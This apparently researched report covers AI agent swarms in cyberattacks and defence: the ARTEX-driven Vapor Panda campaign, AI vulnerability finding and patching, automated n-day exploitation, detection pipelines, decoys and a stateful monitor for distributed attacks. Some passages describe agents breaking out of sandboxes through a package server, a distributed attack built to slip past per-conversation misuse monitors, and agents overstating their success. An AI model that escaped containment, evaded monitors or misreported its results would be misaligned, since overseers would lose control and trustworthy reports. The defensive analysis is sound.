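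CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced data theft from South Korean financial institutions through infrastructure linked to the attack. According to the FBI, the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI also describes a separate compromise that affected ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers and gave attackers a path to more than 2,250 of those customers' own clients.

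The fullest account of how people and agents divided the work concerns a China-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike, another security company, calls Vapor Panda. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the group began using ARTEX on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries, defence companies and telecommunications providers. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got into nine of them and kept working inside.

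The agents chose and ran commands, and tried another route when one failed. In a single intrusion, the planners processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. The operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points and sometimes supplied the decisive material. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory that contained authentication keys. Apparently nobody had changed the keys since. The agent used them to pose as an administrator and read mailboxes, where it found the settings for the organisation's remote-access system. It then reached the internal network using another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak.

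CrowdStrike learned this from the server controlling the agents, which intermittently exposed the group's tools, target files and agent transcripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). Bot Mutiny also notes that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a government or a victim. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agents were told and tried, but they are less reliable about what was achieved, since agents can overstate their success. The nine intrusions that CrowdStrike confirmed therefore deserve more weight than the 200 targets.

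Zorz, citing a report by the security company Kaspersky, describes a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which people did more of the work. The attackers broke in by hand through a database server, explored for about a day and were then inactive for two weeks. They then began using CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework. Within two minutes the agent had secured lasting access and examined the machine, and it spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour.

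The model in that campaign ran on the attackers' server. The program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only executed the commands it received, so a defender who searched the machine for a language model would not have found one. Kaspersky suspects a Chinese-speaking operator because of comments in the scripts, a Chinese online service the attackers used, and server restarts that fell mostly within business hours.

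Cisco Talos describes another framework of this kind, Hephaestus, which an attacker can install with one script and control through the messaging app Telegram. It also found more than 700 reachable installations of a similar framework, PentAGI. In *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend*, Marchive (2026) writes that the wave of attacks began in Asia in September and was still growing on 1 December, but does not present the situation as hopeless for defenders.

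### What the public record leaves out

Most of these reports come from companies that sell defences, models or both, and so have a commercial reason to stress how new and fast the attacks are. The basic facts about ARTEX are well supported, because competing firms and the FBI describe the same framework. But claims about a single campaign usually rest on one company's evidence.

Victims confirm such attacks less often. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security vendor Tenable, says that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026. Agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Google announced the "first fully automated" attack four months later, but outsiders cannot easily check what separates it from a nearly autonomous one.

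Failed attacks rarely appear in the record, so it is impossible to calculate how often agents succeed. The share of targets with confirmed intrusions, nine out of more than 200 (under 5%), is not a success rate because CrowdStrike may have missed some intrusions and the group may have barely tried some targets.

Undetected attacks are missing too. Their absence probably distorts the picture more, and probably makes attacking agents look clumsier than they are. Investigators learned about these campaigns from servers left open, accounts with a commercial model provider, or the traces of a noisy break-in. A group that ran its own model, secured its server and worked slowly would be much less likely to be detected.

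The record also does not show that agents have replaced older methods of attack. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. The 2026 cases weaken the claim about AI more than the claim about human and systemic failures. The keys in the Greek case were years old, and Tenable finds that weak protection of identities and logins was the common way in across the seven incidents it grouped.

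### Traces that might reveal a swarm

Defenders would like to recognise a swarm from its behaviour rather than wait for an attacker to leave a server open. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), a study for Cisco Talos, lists behavioural traces left by OpenAI agents that, from June 2026, broke out of their closed training and test environments and reached websites and databases on the public internet. Fetterman thinks three of these may carry over to frameworks like ARTEX: results stored in persistent places, bursts of activity separated by pauses, and labels that agents give themselves. However, OpenAI's agents had to improvise with public internet services, and attackers who build their own infrastructure leave fewer visible traces.

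An agent loses its findings when its run ends unless it stores them somewhere lasting. OpenAI's agents stored theirs where outsiders could find them, while deliberate attackers keep theirs private. Vapor Panda's agents kept their findings in ARTEX's shared graph, and Hexstrike's agent had its own lasting memory. Agents have therefore stored findings this way in real attacks, but the victim would not normally see it because the store can be on the attacker's server. To hide the store, an attacker needs little more than a rented machine and the care to secure it. Giving up the store would be a much bigger setback, since the agents would repeat each other's work.

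The timing of commands is harder to hide. A model reads the result of one step, reasons about it, and then issues the next commands, often several in quick succession. The victim may see a burst, a pause and another burst. Real attacks have shown the speed. bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026), a Thai news report on the Vapor Panda campaign, gives a rate of more than 1,500 commands an hour, over 37 times that of a human. But an hourly rate does not reveal pauses for reasoning, and the operators may have chosen the gaps of several days in the Kaspersky case. The pattern of bursts and pauses is still more an expectation than an established sign of deliberate attacks.

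An attacker could disguise the rhythm by adding random delays, but this would slow the attack. At the human pace implied by the figures above, about 40 commands an hour, an hour of the agents' work would take more than a day and a half, giving a defender much longer to notice and respond. A patient spy could accept the delay and lose little overall by attacking many organisations slowly at once, but a criminal racing to use stolen passwords before their owners change them would lose more. Filling in the pauses is also difficult, because an agent that sends commands without waiting to read the last result would be guessing what to do next.

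Timing can also mislead defenders. Ordinary scripts run in bursts, and a company's own AI agents pause to reason just as an attacker's do. An alert based on timing alone would flag many of them, so timing is more useful as a reason to look closely at an account that is already behaving oddly.

Labels are the easiest of these traces to remove. When many agents share a workspace, they may put names or numbers on files and messages to show which agent is doing what. Fetterman notes that these labels can reveal how a swarm has divided its work. This is still only an expectation for deliberate attackers, and ARTEX has less need for labels visible to a victim because it tracks progress in its own graph. An operator could also easily tell the agents to use random names and keep the key to those names on the control server, though an agent might sometimes fail to follow the instruction. If a label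 turns up on a compromised machine, it is worth searching for similar ones elsewhere, because a file marked as the work of agent 7 suggests that there are at least six other agents.

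## Finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them

Many of the intrusions described so far relied on weaknesses that defenders could have fixed beforehand, such as years-old keys or an account with too many rights. Groups of agents can search for such weaknesses all year round and help repair them. They work in a loop that restarts whenever the software or its configuration changes.

### The loop, step by step

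The loop begins with an agent mapping the machine-parts company's website. The agent lists everything an outsider can reach, such as the upload page and the login form, and traces where the data goes next. It also reads the configuration, since a flaw in the upload page matters more if the web server runs with administrator rights. A coordinator can then give each search agent an area small enough to fit in its context. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for giving selected organisations its Mythos models, describes tools that map the code, start subagents to scan it, sort their findings and write reports.

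Next, the search agents propose flaws. Agents that run on the same model and read the same code tend to notice the same things, so it helps to give them different methods. *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes several methods OpenAI tried with the security firm Trail of Bits. In one, agents studied old, published flaws and looked for similar ones in other software. In another, they built fuzzers, programs that feed a target huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They also compared programs that implement the same standard, because if two of them treat the same input differently, one may have a bug.

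A separate agent then tries to reproduce each suspected flaw. It builds a copy of the website on a closed-off machine, uploads a test file and checks whether the server runs a command it shouldn't. Google's repair agent CodeMender does this by building and running exploits in sandboxes that the customer manages, according to *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026).

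Reproducing flaws cuts false reports because the result depends on how the program behaves. A second model that only reads the code may repeat the first one's mistake, but a mistaken theory will rarely make the server run a command. Suppose search agents make 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are real flaws. If the reproducing agent confirms 80 of the real flaws and wrongly passes 5 of the other 900 proposals, the share of real flaws rises from 10% to 94%, but the list omits the 20 real flaws that the agent couldn't trigger.

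A reproduced fault isn't always a vulnerability, because the program may crash only on input that no outsider can send. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, received five findings from Anthropic's Mythos model. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

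The next step is to remove duplicates, which a swarm produces in large numbers. Ten agents may report ten different crashes with the same cause, or a flaw the developers already know about. In Trail of Bits' system, each proposal had to pass two agents that looked for false positives, then duplicate checks, before an engineer saw it.

Another agent writes the patch, which should repair the cause of the flaw rather than just make the upload page reject the test file. A tester then reruns the exploit, which must now fail, and the program's existing tests, which must still pass. Using a different agent as the tester helps, because it can try variations of the exploit that the patch's writer didn't think of. The developers review the change and release it, ideally to a few machines first so that they can withdraw it if something breaks.

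The patch is new code and may contain new flaws, so the search starts again with the code that changed. OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and developers fixed three of them within days after the faulty code was added.

### The DARPA contests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated versions of this loop long before language models could run it. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven computer systems attacked each other's programs and patched their own without human help. The programs ran on a simplified operating system DARPA made for the contest. A team's score in each round was the product of three marks: whether a program still worked properly, whether it withstood rivals' exploits, and how many rivals the team's own exploits hit. A patch that slowed a program down or broke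 it therefore lost the team points even if it closed the flaw. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 points despite malfunctioning partway through, and the runner-up, Xandra, scored 262,036.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software with flaws that DARPA had planted in it. Seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing. A working patch earned up to three times as many points as proof of a flaw, and late or inaccurate submissions earned fewer points. Team Atlanta won with about 393 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219 and Theori with 211. Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

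Automated judges made the final decision on whether a patch was acceptable in the contests, but in real projects people make that decision, and they may have hundreds of other reports to read.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have found and fixed

Anthropic (2026) gives the most detailed figures, on a public dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. Six outside security firms check many of the findings before anyone reports them.

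| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates proposed by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages aren't strictly sequential, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check. The 94.2% confirmation rate also needs careful interpretation, because it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will probably never fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In November the company lowered its count of reports after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings, so even a well-funded programme struggles to identify duplicates.

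Garrity, of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's figures with the company's detailed public ledger after almost five months of the programme. The dashboard counted 421 patched findings, but the ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity also questions the confirmation rate, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That argument is weaker, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and files a new one. The severity gap is more damaging, because maintainers who cannot trust the ratings don't know what to fix first. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called an earlier set of Anthropic's figures "fishy" and objected that the company would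 not release details.

OpenAI's totals are much larger, but they measure something else. In June, *Daybreak* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had automatically marked about 500,000 more. The first number is better evidence, because software can count a finding as fixed when somebody deleted or rewrote the code for another reason. Neither number shows how many findings were exploitable.

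OpenAI's programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, is smaller and more selective. In the first sprint, engineers worked on 19 projects and found hundreds of issues. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that maintainers had already accepted 37 patches. Engineers checked every security issue by hand before reporting it, because the models still produced many false positives. Trying to reproduce flagged issues can greatly shorten the list. When OpenAI searched the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, its model flagged hundreds of issues and automatically produced working demonstrations for 32.

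In October 2025, Google reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. A year later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that Google's new model, Carbon, scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding and proving flaws in complex software. OpenAI's specialised security model had scored 69.8% in June. Google is offering Carbon to vetted defenders first. The rise in scores suggests that the number of candidate flaws will keep growing, but it gives little indication of how quickly anyone will fix them.

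### The repair bottleneck

Suppose a software company's agents confirm 50 flaws a week and its developers can repair 30. The backlog grows by 20 a week, to 200 after ten weeks and 1,040 after a year. If the developers repair flaws in the order they arrive, one confirmed at the end of the year will wait about 35 weeks. If better search raises the number of confirmed flaws to 100 a week, the backlog will grow by 70 a week instead.

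False reports also take up the developers' time. If the company receives 50 false reports a week, and rejecting one takes a fifth as long as a repair, the developers lose the time for 10 repairs. They then fix only 20 of the week's 50 real flaws, and the backlog grows by 30. If only 10 of the real flaws are serious and the developers can tell which, they can fix those first and keep up with them. So reproducing flaws and rating their severity accurately helps a busy project more than finding extra ones.

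Anthropic's figures show a real backlog of this kind. Between Garrity's analysis and 2 November, candidates rose by 11,813 and patches by 208, or about 57 new candidates for every patch. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many candidates are minor or duplicates and some patches go uncounted. But Anthropic says that human review is the limiting step and that some maintainers have asked it to slow down. In May, it reported that high and critical flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average.

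Open-source projects have the hardest time fixing flaws because few people maintain them. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Companies can fix their own code faster. Anthropic's customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, partly because they didn't need to coordinate with volunteers.

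Agents can write more patches, but somebody must still decide whether each one is right for the project. Programmes that supply tested patches and an engineer to answer questions therefore help more than those that send only reports. Delay can also make reports redundant. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

### Whether a public patch helps attackers first

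A patch protects only those who install it. An attacker can compare the code before and after the patch to find the flaw, then attack machines that still run the old version. Security people call a flaw that is already public an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day.

Agents now do this comparison without supervision. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, the system behind what Google called the first fully automated attack. It continuously compares versions of popular web software before and after each patch, drafts an exploit when it finds a likely flaw, and runs it. Investigators found data stolen from victims on the same server as exploit_agent.

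Recent cases show how little time users may have. Criminals exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software as zero-days in late August 2026. Once the flaws were public, researchers using language models produced working exploits within a day, and a campaign that started four days after disclosure hit hundreds of organisations. Earlier in the year, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week.

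These cases are conspicuous, but most flaws are never attacked. Markovic reports Google data showing that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but that only 0.23% of the year's flaws were seen in attacks. That share leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Attackers still exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and Google suspects that most of the growth came from n-days. Attackers may be more interested in flaws found by AI, since half of these let them run commands remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws.

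If an exposed system has a flaw that attackers want to exploit, a public patch now probably helps a prepared attacker sooner than it protects an organisation that takes a week to install it. The software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw. This delay offers little protection against a system like exploit_agent, which needs only the code from before and after the patch.

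Withholding a patch would usually be worse than releasing it, because others can find the same flaw. Two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a flaw in its Firefox browser that OpenAI had found. Five of the six teams that had planned to attack Firefox withdrew, which suggests that several had been relying on the same flaw, which criminals could also have found.

Defenders can instead install patches sooner or prepare other protection in advance. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026 describes this approach for critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The security firm Calif found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, found it independently. While PHP's maintainers prepared the fix, Cloudflare and other companies prepared protections to have ready before the flaws became public. Providers of online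 services have a further advantage because they can repair their own servers without first giving anyone a patch.

### Testing properties that must always hold

Some flaws will remain whatever the developers do, so defenders also need to know that the barriers around each machine still work. A security invariant is a property that must always hold, such as "this machine cannot reach the internet" or "a customer can open only their own drawings". Continuous testing means trying to violate that property after every change and at regular intervals, rather than trusting the settings meant to enforce it.

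For the first example, a small program on the machine tries to connect to an outside server that the company controls. If the connection succeeds, the program raises an alert and can block the change that allowed it. For the second, a program creates two customer accounts and tries to open one customer's drawings from the other's account. Conventional software can run both tests with little computing power, so agents are more useful for deciding what to test. In OpenAI's work with Trail of Bits, engineers used agents to turn software specifications into such tests. The tests exposed notable differences between the specifications and what the software did.

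Agents can also look for indirect routes. The sandbox in OpenAI's July tests had no direct internet access, but agents got out through the shared package server. A test that tried only a direct connection would have missed this flaw. An agent told to get out by any route might have found it first. OpenAI has since decided to attack its own defences continuously.

A failed invariant test is usually a much stronger signal than an ordinary alert, because no legitimate activity should cause it. Most failures will be mistakes or exceptions that somebody forgot to record. A pass is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the routes it covered are closed. The test can also break without anyone noticing, so it makes sense to occasionally open a harmless route on purpose and check that the alarm goes off.

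### Replaying attacks on a copy of the network

An invariant test can reveal a gap, but closing the gap may break something the company needs. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests proposed defences on a copy of the network, which runs the real software of commercial firewalls, switches and routers. A program called Caldera runs a scripted attack on the copy and records which steps succeed.

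One agent reads the record and suggests a defence, such as a new firewall rule. A second turns the suggestion into device commands. A third criticises the commands and can send them back for up to five rounds. Caldera then repeats the attack, and a judging agent compares the results. If nine of ten attack steps succeeded before and six succeed afterwards, the defence has reduced the success rate by 30 percentage points. The copy must also pass two connection checks, a ping to another internal machine and a request to a website.

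The researchers ran four kinds of attack, including ransomware and data theft, on three networks of different sizes. They counted a defence as successful if it stopped at least some of the attack and passed both connection checks.

| Arrangement | Successful defences | Defences that kept connections working |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in all three roles | 10.7% | 92.0% |
| Separate agents, no revision | 38.6% | 94.3% |
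| Separate agents with a critic | 46.7% | 88.0% |

All three arrangements used the same model and tools, so this is better evidence for specialisation than most of the comparisons described earlier. About three quarters of the improvement came from separating the roles. The critic's revisions raised the success rate further but also pushed the agents towards stricter rules, which broke connections more often.

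The definition of success is generous, because an attack that loses one step may still reach its goal. When the researchers combined successful defences on one network, the reduction in attack steps levelled off at 52% by the fourth defence. The attacker also followed a fixed script. A group like Vapor Panda, whose agents tried another route when one failed, might have got around many of these defences.

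A ping and a web request are a weak test of whether a business can still work, since a rule could pass both and still cut off the company's email. In COHORT, people decide whether to install a defence on the real network, and they would first need to check the applications their company depends on.

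## Detecting attacks in running systems, including attacks split among many agents

An organisation that has fixed its known flaws and tested its firewalls still has to watch for intruders. Most organisations do this in a series of steps that turn millions of recorded events into a few decisions. An attack can be missed at any step, and one split among many agents is especially hard to catch because most steps involve judging small pieces of activity separately.

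### From an event to a verdict

Suppose the machine-parts company's web server starts a strange command program at 2:51 a.m. In the first step, collection, the server's sensor sends a record of this to the SIEM. If the server has no working sensor, the later steps have no record to use.

The next step is filtering, in which software removes duplicates and routine records and puts the rest into a common format. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated attack that produced 1,229,728 lines of log in five minutes. Converting the log into statements of which program did what to which file or connection reduced it to 5,198 lines. Some models did better on every task with the compact version, but others did not. Filtering can also remove evidence of an attack, since a rule that discards routine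 logins by maintenance staff will discard the intruder's login too.

The filtered records then pass through detection rules. One rule raises an alert because the web server has never started a command program before. During triage, an agent checks how important the machine is and whether the same alert appears every night. If the company's backup software also starts at about 2:50, the agent might wrongly close the alert.

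Linking joins the alert to other events by account, machine and time. At 2:58 the strange program reads a file of passwords. At 3:04 the maintenance account logs in to the file server from the web server, and at 3:40 the file server sends a large amount of data abroad. The alert, the password read and the login all involve the web server, and the login and the data transfer both involve the file server. Linking works best if it can also use events that triage ranked low, because some attacks produce only weak signals, as the early probing of Hugging Face did.

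Investigating agents then take the whole chain, look for more evidence and reach a verdict. They can close the case, pass it to a person or ask for another round of searches.

Each step in detection can miss an attack. Suppose 95% of an intruder's traces reach the SIEM, filters and rules turn 80% of those into alerts, triage keeps 90% of the alerts, and investigators judge 97% of the remaining ones correctly. A single trace then has a 66% chance of leading to a correct verdict. If the intruder leaves three traces and their chances are independent, at least one leads to a correct verdict 96% of the time. The chances are not independent if all three traces are on a machine without a sensor, because then all three are lost.

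Wrongly closing an alert is usually worse than wrongly escalating it, because nobody looks at a closed alert again. Yet Tsegai and colleagues found that their five single-agent methods made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating it. The agents also tended to treat an empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless, though they may only have searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. With one common method, agents closed 98.6% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something.

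The researchers' four-agent group therefore escalates an alert only when it has concrete evidence of malicious activity, and closes one only when it has positive evidence that the event was harmless or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing it. The agents record their evidence and arguments in a ledger that they can add to but not rewrite. In the tests, the judging agent corrected 31 wrong proposals and overturned no correct ones. The group did almost as well with a small open-weight model, so the procedure seems to account for much of the improvement.

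The five single-agent methods also made different mistakes, although they all ran on the same model. The best one caught 59.6% of the attack alerts. Escalating every alert that any of the five flagged would have caught 88.4%, but it would also have escalated 14% of the harmless alerts, which is far too many when real attacks are rare.

### How well language models do this work

Published scores range from almost perfect to almost zero. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much each test narrows the problem before the model starts.

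*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 609 multiple-choice questions about reports of what malicious programs had done in a closed environment. A model had to select every correct option, from as many as ten, and no wrong ones. Models answered 23–34% of these questions correctly, and 43–53% of similar questions about published reports on attackers. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) objects that this format does not require a model to extract evidence from raw telemetry. The scores are therefore a weak guide to how well models can monitor running systems, and they are more than a year old.

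Newer tests make models search for evidence. *ExCyTIn-Bench*, for example, has 7,542 questions about attacks recorded in 57 tables of Microsoft cloud logs. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used a public training exercise with 31 questions about two intrusions at a fictional company. The models could search the logs and usually received the answers to earlier questions, as if continuing an investigation. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, and two versions of GPT-5.6 earned over 91%.

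Since the exercise dates from 2017, the models' training data may include its answers. To check this, the researchers removed the logs and all other tools. Opus 4.8 still earned 74.8% of the points when it had the answers to earlier questions, and 50.0% without them. Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4% with the logs and only 19.9% without, so its score is much better evidence that it can investigate. A larger budget didn't reliably help. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, because the extra searches often came after it had missed the important evidence.

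Models can also judge an alert well when someone gives them the relevant data. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms in two small sets of alerts and caught most of the attacks. But one set had 100 alerts, half of them real attacks, and the other had 35 alerts with five attacks, so neither resembles a normal day in a security operations centre.

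Harmless activity is harder to distinguish from attacks in longer logs. In triage tests using logs from a DARPA exercise, Anand and colleagues found that all five models recognised all five attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless pieces of log, and GPT-5 flagged 12. The models often treated unusual names and heavy program activity as suspicious, though a company's own maintenance scripts can easily show either. Lateral movement was the hardest task, and the best model found 7 of 19 instances in the DARPA logs.

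*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) reports the lowest scores. It gave agents between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records with no alert or question to start from. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. According to Security Today (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro levelled off at around 2%, often because they treated the search as complete and stopped. The test is severe, because a defender can recognise an intrusion without finding every malicious event. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar also work for a security vendor, which has an interest in showing that a model alone is not enough.

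These results aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models and scoring. None of the tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. Even so, the results suggest that defenders should use methods that need less computation to find a suspicious part of the telemetry, then have agents investigate it.

### Decoys

Defenders can detect intruders with little effort by planting decoys, which are resources that look valuable but have no legitimate use, such as a fake password or a file of invented customer records. Anyone who touches a decoy is either an intruder or someone who made a mistake.

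The machine-parts company could put a false administrator password in the file where the intruder found the real maintenance password. A single attempt to log in with it would justify an investigation. If each machine held a different false password, the attempt would also reveal which machine the intruder had visited. Decoys may work especially well against swarms that share their findings, because one agent can pass a false password to the others. Defenders can then link all the machines the agents try it from.

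In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) connected a decoy to an investigating agent on Amazon's cloud service. The decoy was a storage area named like a company's finance archive, containing false files with names such as "api_keys.txt". Amazon logged every request to it. Software grouped requests into a session if they shared a network address, access key, account identity and storage area, and each came within 15 minutes of the previous one. Amazon supplies all four details, so an intruder cannot change the grouping by inventing a file name.

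When a session ended, an agent looked up the account's recent history and permissions and wrote a report. The instructions for writing the report included only details the agent had found. If a detail was missing, the system left out the field instead of leaving it blank, because a model might make something up to fill it.

Decoys also limit the agents' workload. A conventional detector produces more false alerts for agents to investigate as the company grows, but the number of investigations a decoy triggers depends on how often someone touches it.

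The researchers tried ten scripted attacks, which included listing, downloading and deleting files and making requests that were refused. The system fully reconstructed nine, and the researchers could trace every claim in its reports to evidence. This is only an early demonstration, because they scored the results themselves and did not compare the system with a simpler one. They also say reports were ready four to five minutes after the first event, which is hard to reconcile with a system that waits for 15 minutes of inactivity before it starts.

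In the attack that the system failed to reconstruct fully, the intruder listed the files, waited 20 minutes and then downloaded some. The pause exceeded the 15-minute limit, so the system reported two incidents. Raising the limit would delay all other reports, and a patient intruder could wait longer.

Manivannan and Alharthi instead specified a second step, which they did not build. After each session, software would look back over a much longer period, *H*, for sessions with the same account identity or access key. It would give each possible match a score:

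score = *w*₁ × identity overlap + *w*₂ × e^(−*g*/*H*) + *w*₃ × sequence + *w*₄ × file overlap

Here *g* is the time between the two sessions. The sequence term is higher if the sessions make sense as stages of one attack, such as listing files and then downloading them. The weights *w*₁ to *w*₄ set the importance of each term, and the software would join sessions whose score exceeded a threshold. If *H* were 24 hours, a 20-minute gap would give a time term of 0.99, so the delay would barely lower the missed attack's score. A full day's gap would give 0.37.

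The researchers have not chosen the weights, the period or the threshold, so nobody knows how often this step would join unrelated sessions. It would also miss a swarm that used a different stolen account and key for each stage, because it only compares sessions that share an account or a key.

An intruder who recognises a decoy can avoid it and leave no signal. Possible clues include files that all have the same creation date or that no employee opens. The researchers did not test how easily an intruder could spot their decoys. They also warn that text written by an intruder can reach the agent through the logs, a danger their prototype does little to prevent.

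### Why pooling evidence helps

Some attacks never touch a decoy and consist of requests that look only slightly unusual. If an attacker spreads these requests across many monitors, each may record too few to act on, but the combined count may still reveal the attack.

Suppose 45 monitoring agents each see 200 requests a day and normally flag 0.5% of them, or one per agent. If an attacker spreads 100 bad requests evenly across the agents and they flag every one, each agent raises about 2.2 extra flags.

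The standard deviation measures how much a count normally varies by chance. For *n* independent requests with a flag rate of *p*, it is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). This gives about 1.0 for one agent and 6.7 for all 45.

| | Normal flags | Flags during the attack | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| All 45 agents | 45 | 145 | 15 |

An agent that sees three flags has little reason to raise an alarm, because on a normal day three or four of the 45 agents will see at least that many by chance. But a total of 145 flags is practically impossible by chance. The excess grows in proportion to the number of agents, while chance variation grows only with its square root, so pooling the flags increases the ratio of excess to chance variation by a factor of √45, or about 6.7.

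Pooling flags still helps when the agents catch fewer bad requests. If they flag only 20 of the 100, the total is still 3.0 standard deviations above normal, while a single agent's count is only 0.4 above. But pooling too widely can hide an attack. In a fleet of 4,500 agents that normally raises 4,500 flags, the original 100 extra flags would put the total only 1.5 standard deviations above normal, so it makes sense to count flags for smaller groups as well, such as all requests aimed at one customer.

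The calculation depends on knowing the normal rate. If a software update raises that rate from 0.5% to 1%, the fleet will see 90 flags instead of 45. That is 6.7 standard deviations above the old normal, even though there has been no attack. A single agent would see two flags instead of one, a change too small to stand out. Pooling reduces random variation, but it can't remove an error that affects every agent in the same way.

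Normal rates can change quickly. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose 685% from February to June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. A threshold set in February would therefore have been out of date by June.

Even ordinary daily changes make an attack harder to detect. Suppose the agents' normal rates rise and fall together, with a standard deviation of half their average. The attack's excess across the fleet then falls from 15 standard deviations to about 4, while the single agent's falls only from 2.2 to 2.0. Defenders can continually update their estimate of the normal rate, but a patient attacker may then increase the bad requests slowly enough that the estimate rises with them. Comparing the fleet with similar accounts over the same hours helps distinguish an attack from changes that affect everyone, unless the attacker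 is using those accounts too.

Defenders also can't tell from a high total which requests belong to the attack, so they need to look at what the flagged requests have in common.

### Connecting requests across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that lets a company providing AI models detect attacks split among many agents. Such companies usually have another model check each conversation for misuse. This fails against a distributed attack because no single conversation contains enough evidence. The new monitor is "stateful", meaning it remembers earlier conversations from all accounts and uses them to judge new requests.

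To test it, the researchers first built a distributed attack. A coordinating model knew the full goal, gave separate agents narrow jobs that it described as ordinary engineering work, and combined their results. The goals were hard puzzles from hacking competitions, not attacks on real organisations. The coordinator, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten puzzles alone but 37–40% with help from agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2. A standard monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as an attack split into steps within one conversation.

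The stateful monitor handles each new request in four steps.

1. **Scoring.** A standard monitor reads the request, *x*, with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score, *s*, between 0 and 1.
2. **Embedding.** Another model turns the text into an embedding, *e*, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
3. **Clustering.** The system keeps *M* groups of related conversations, called clusters, each with a central point, *c*ⱼ. It finds the cluster with the greatest similarity to the request, *r* = max (*e* · *c*ⱼ), where the dot means multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. If *r* is below a threshold, τ, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest one and slightly shifts its centre. The cluster stores the request and its score, without duplicates.
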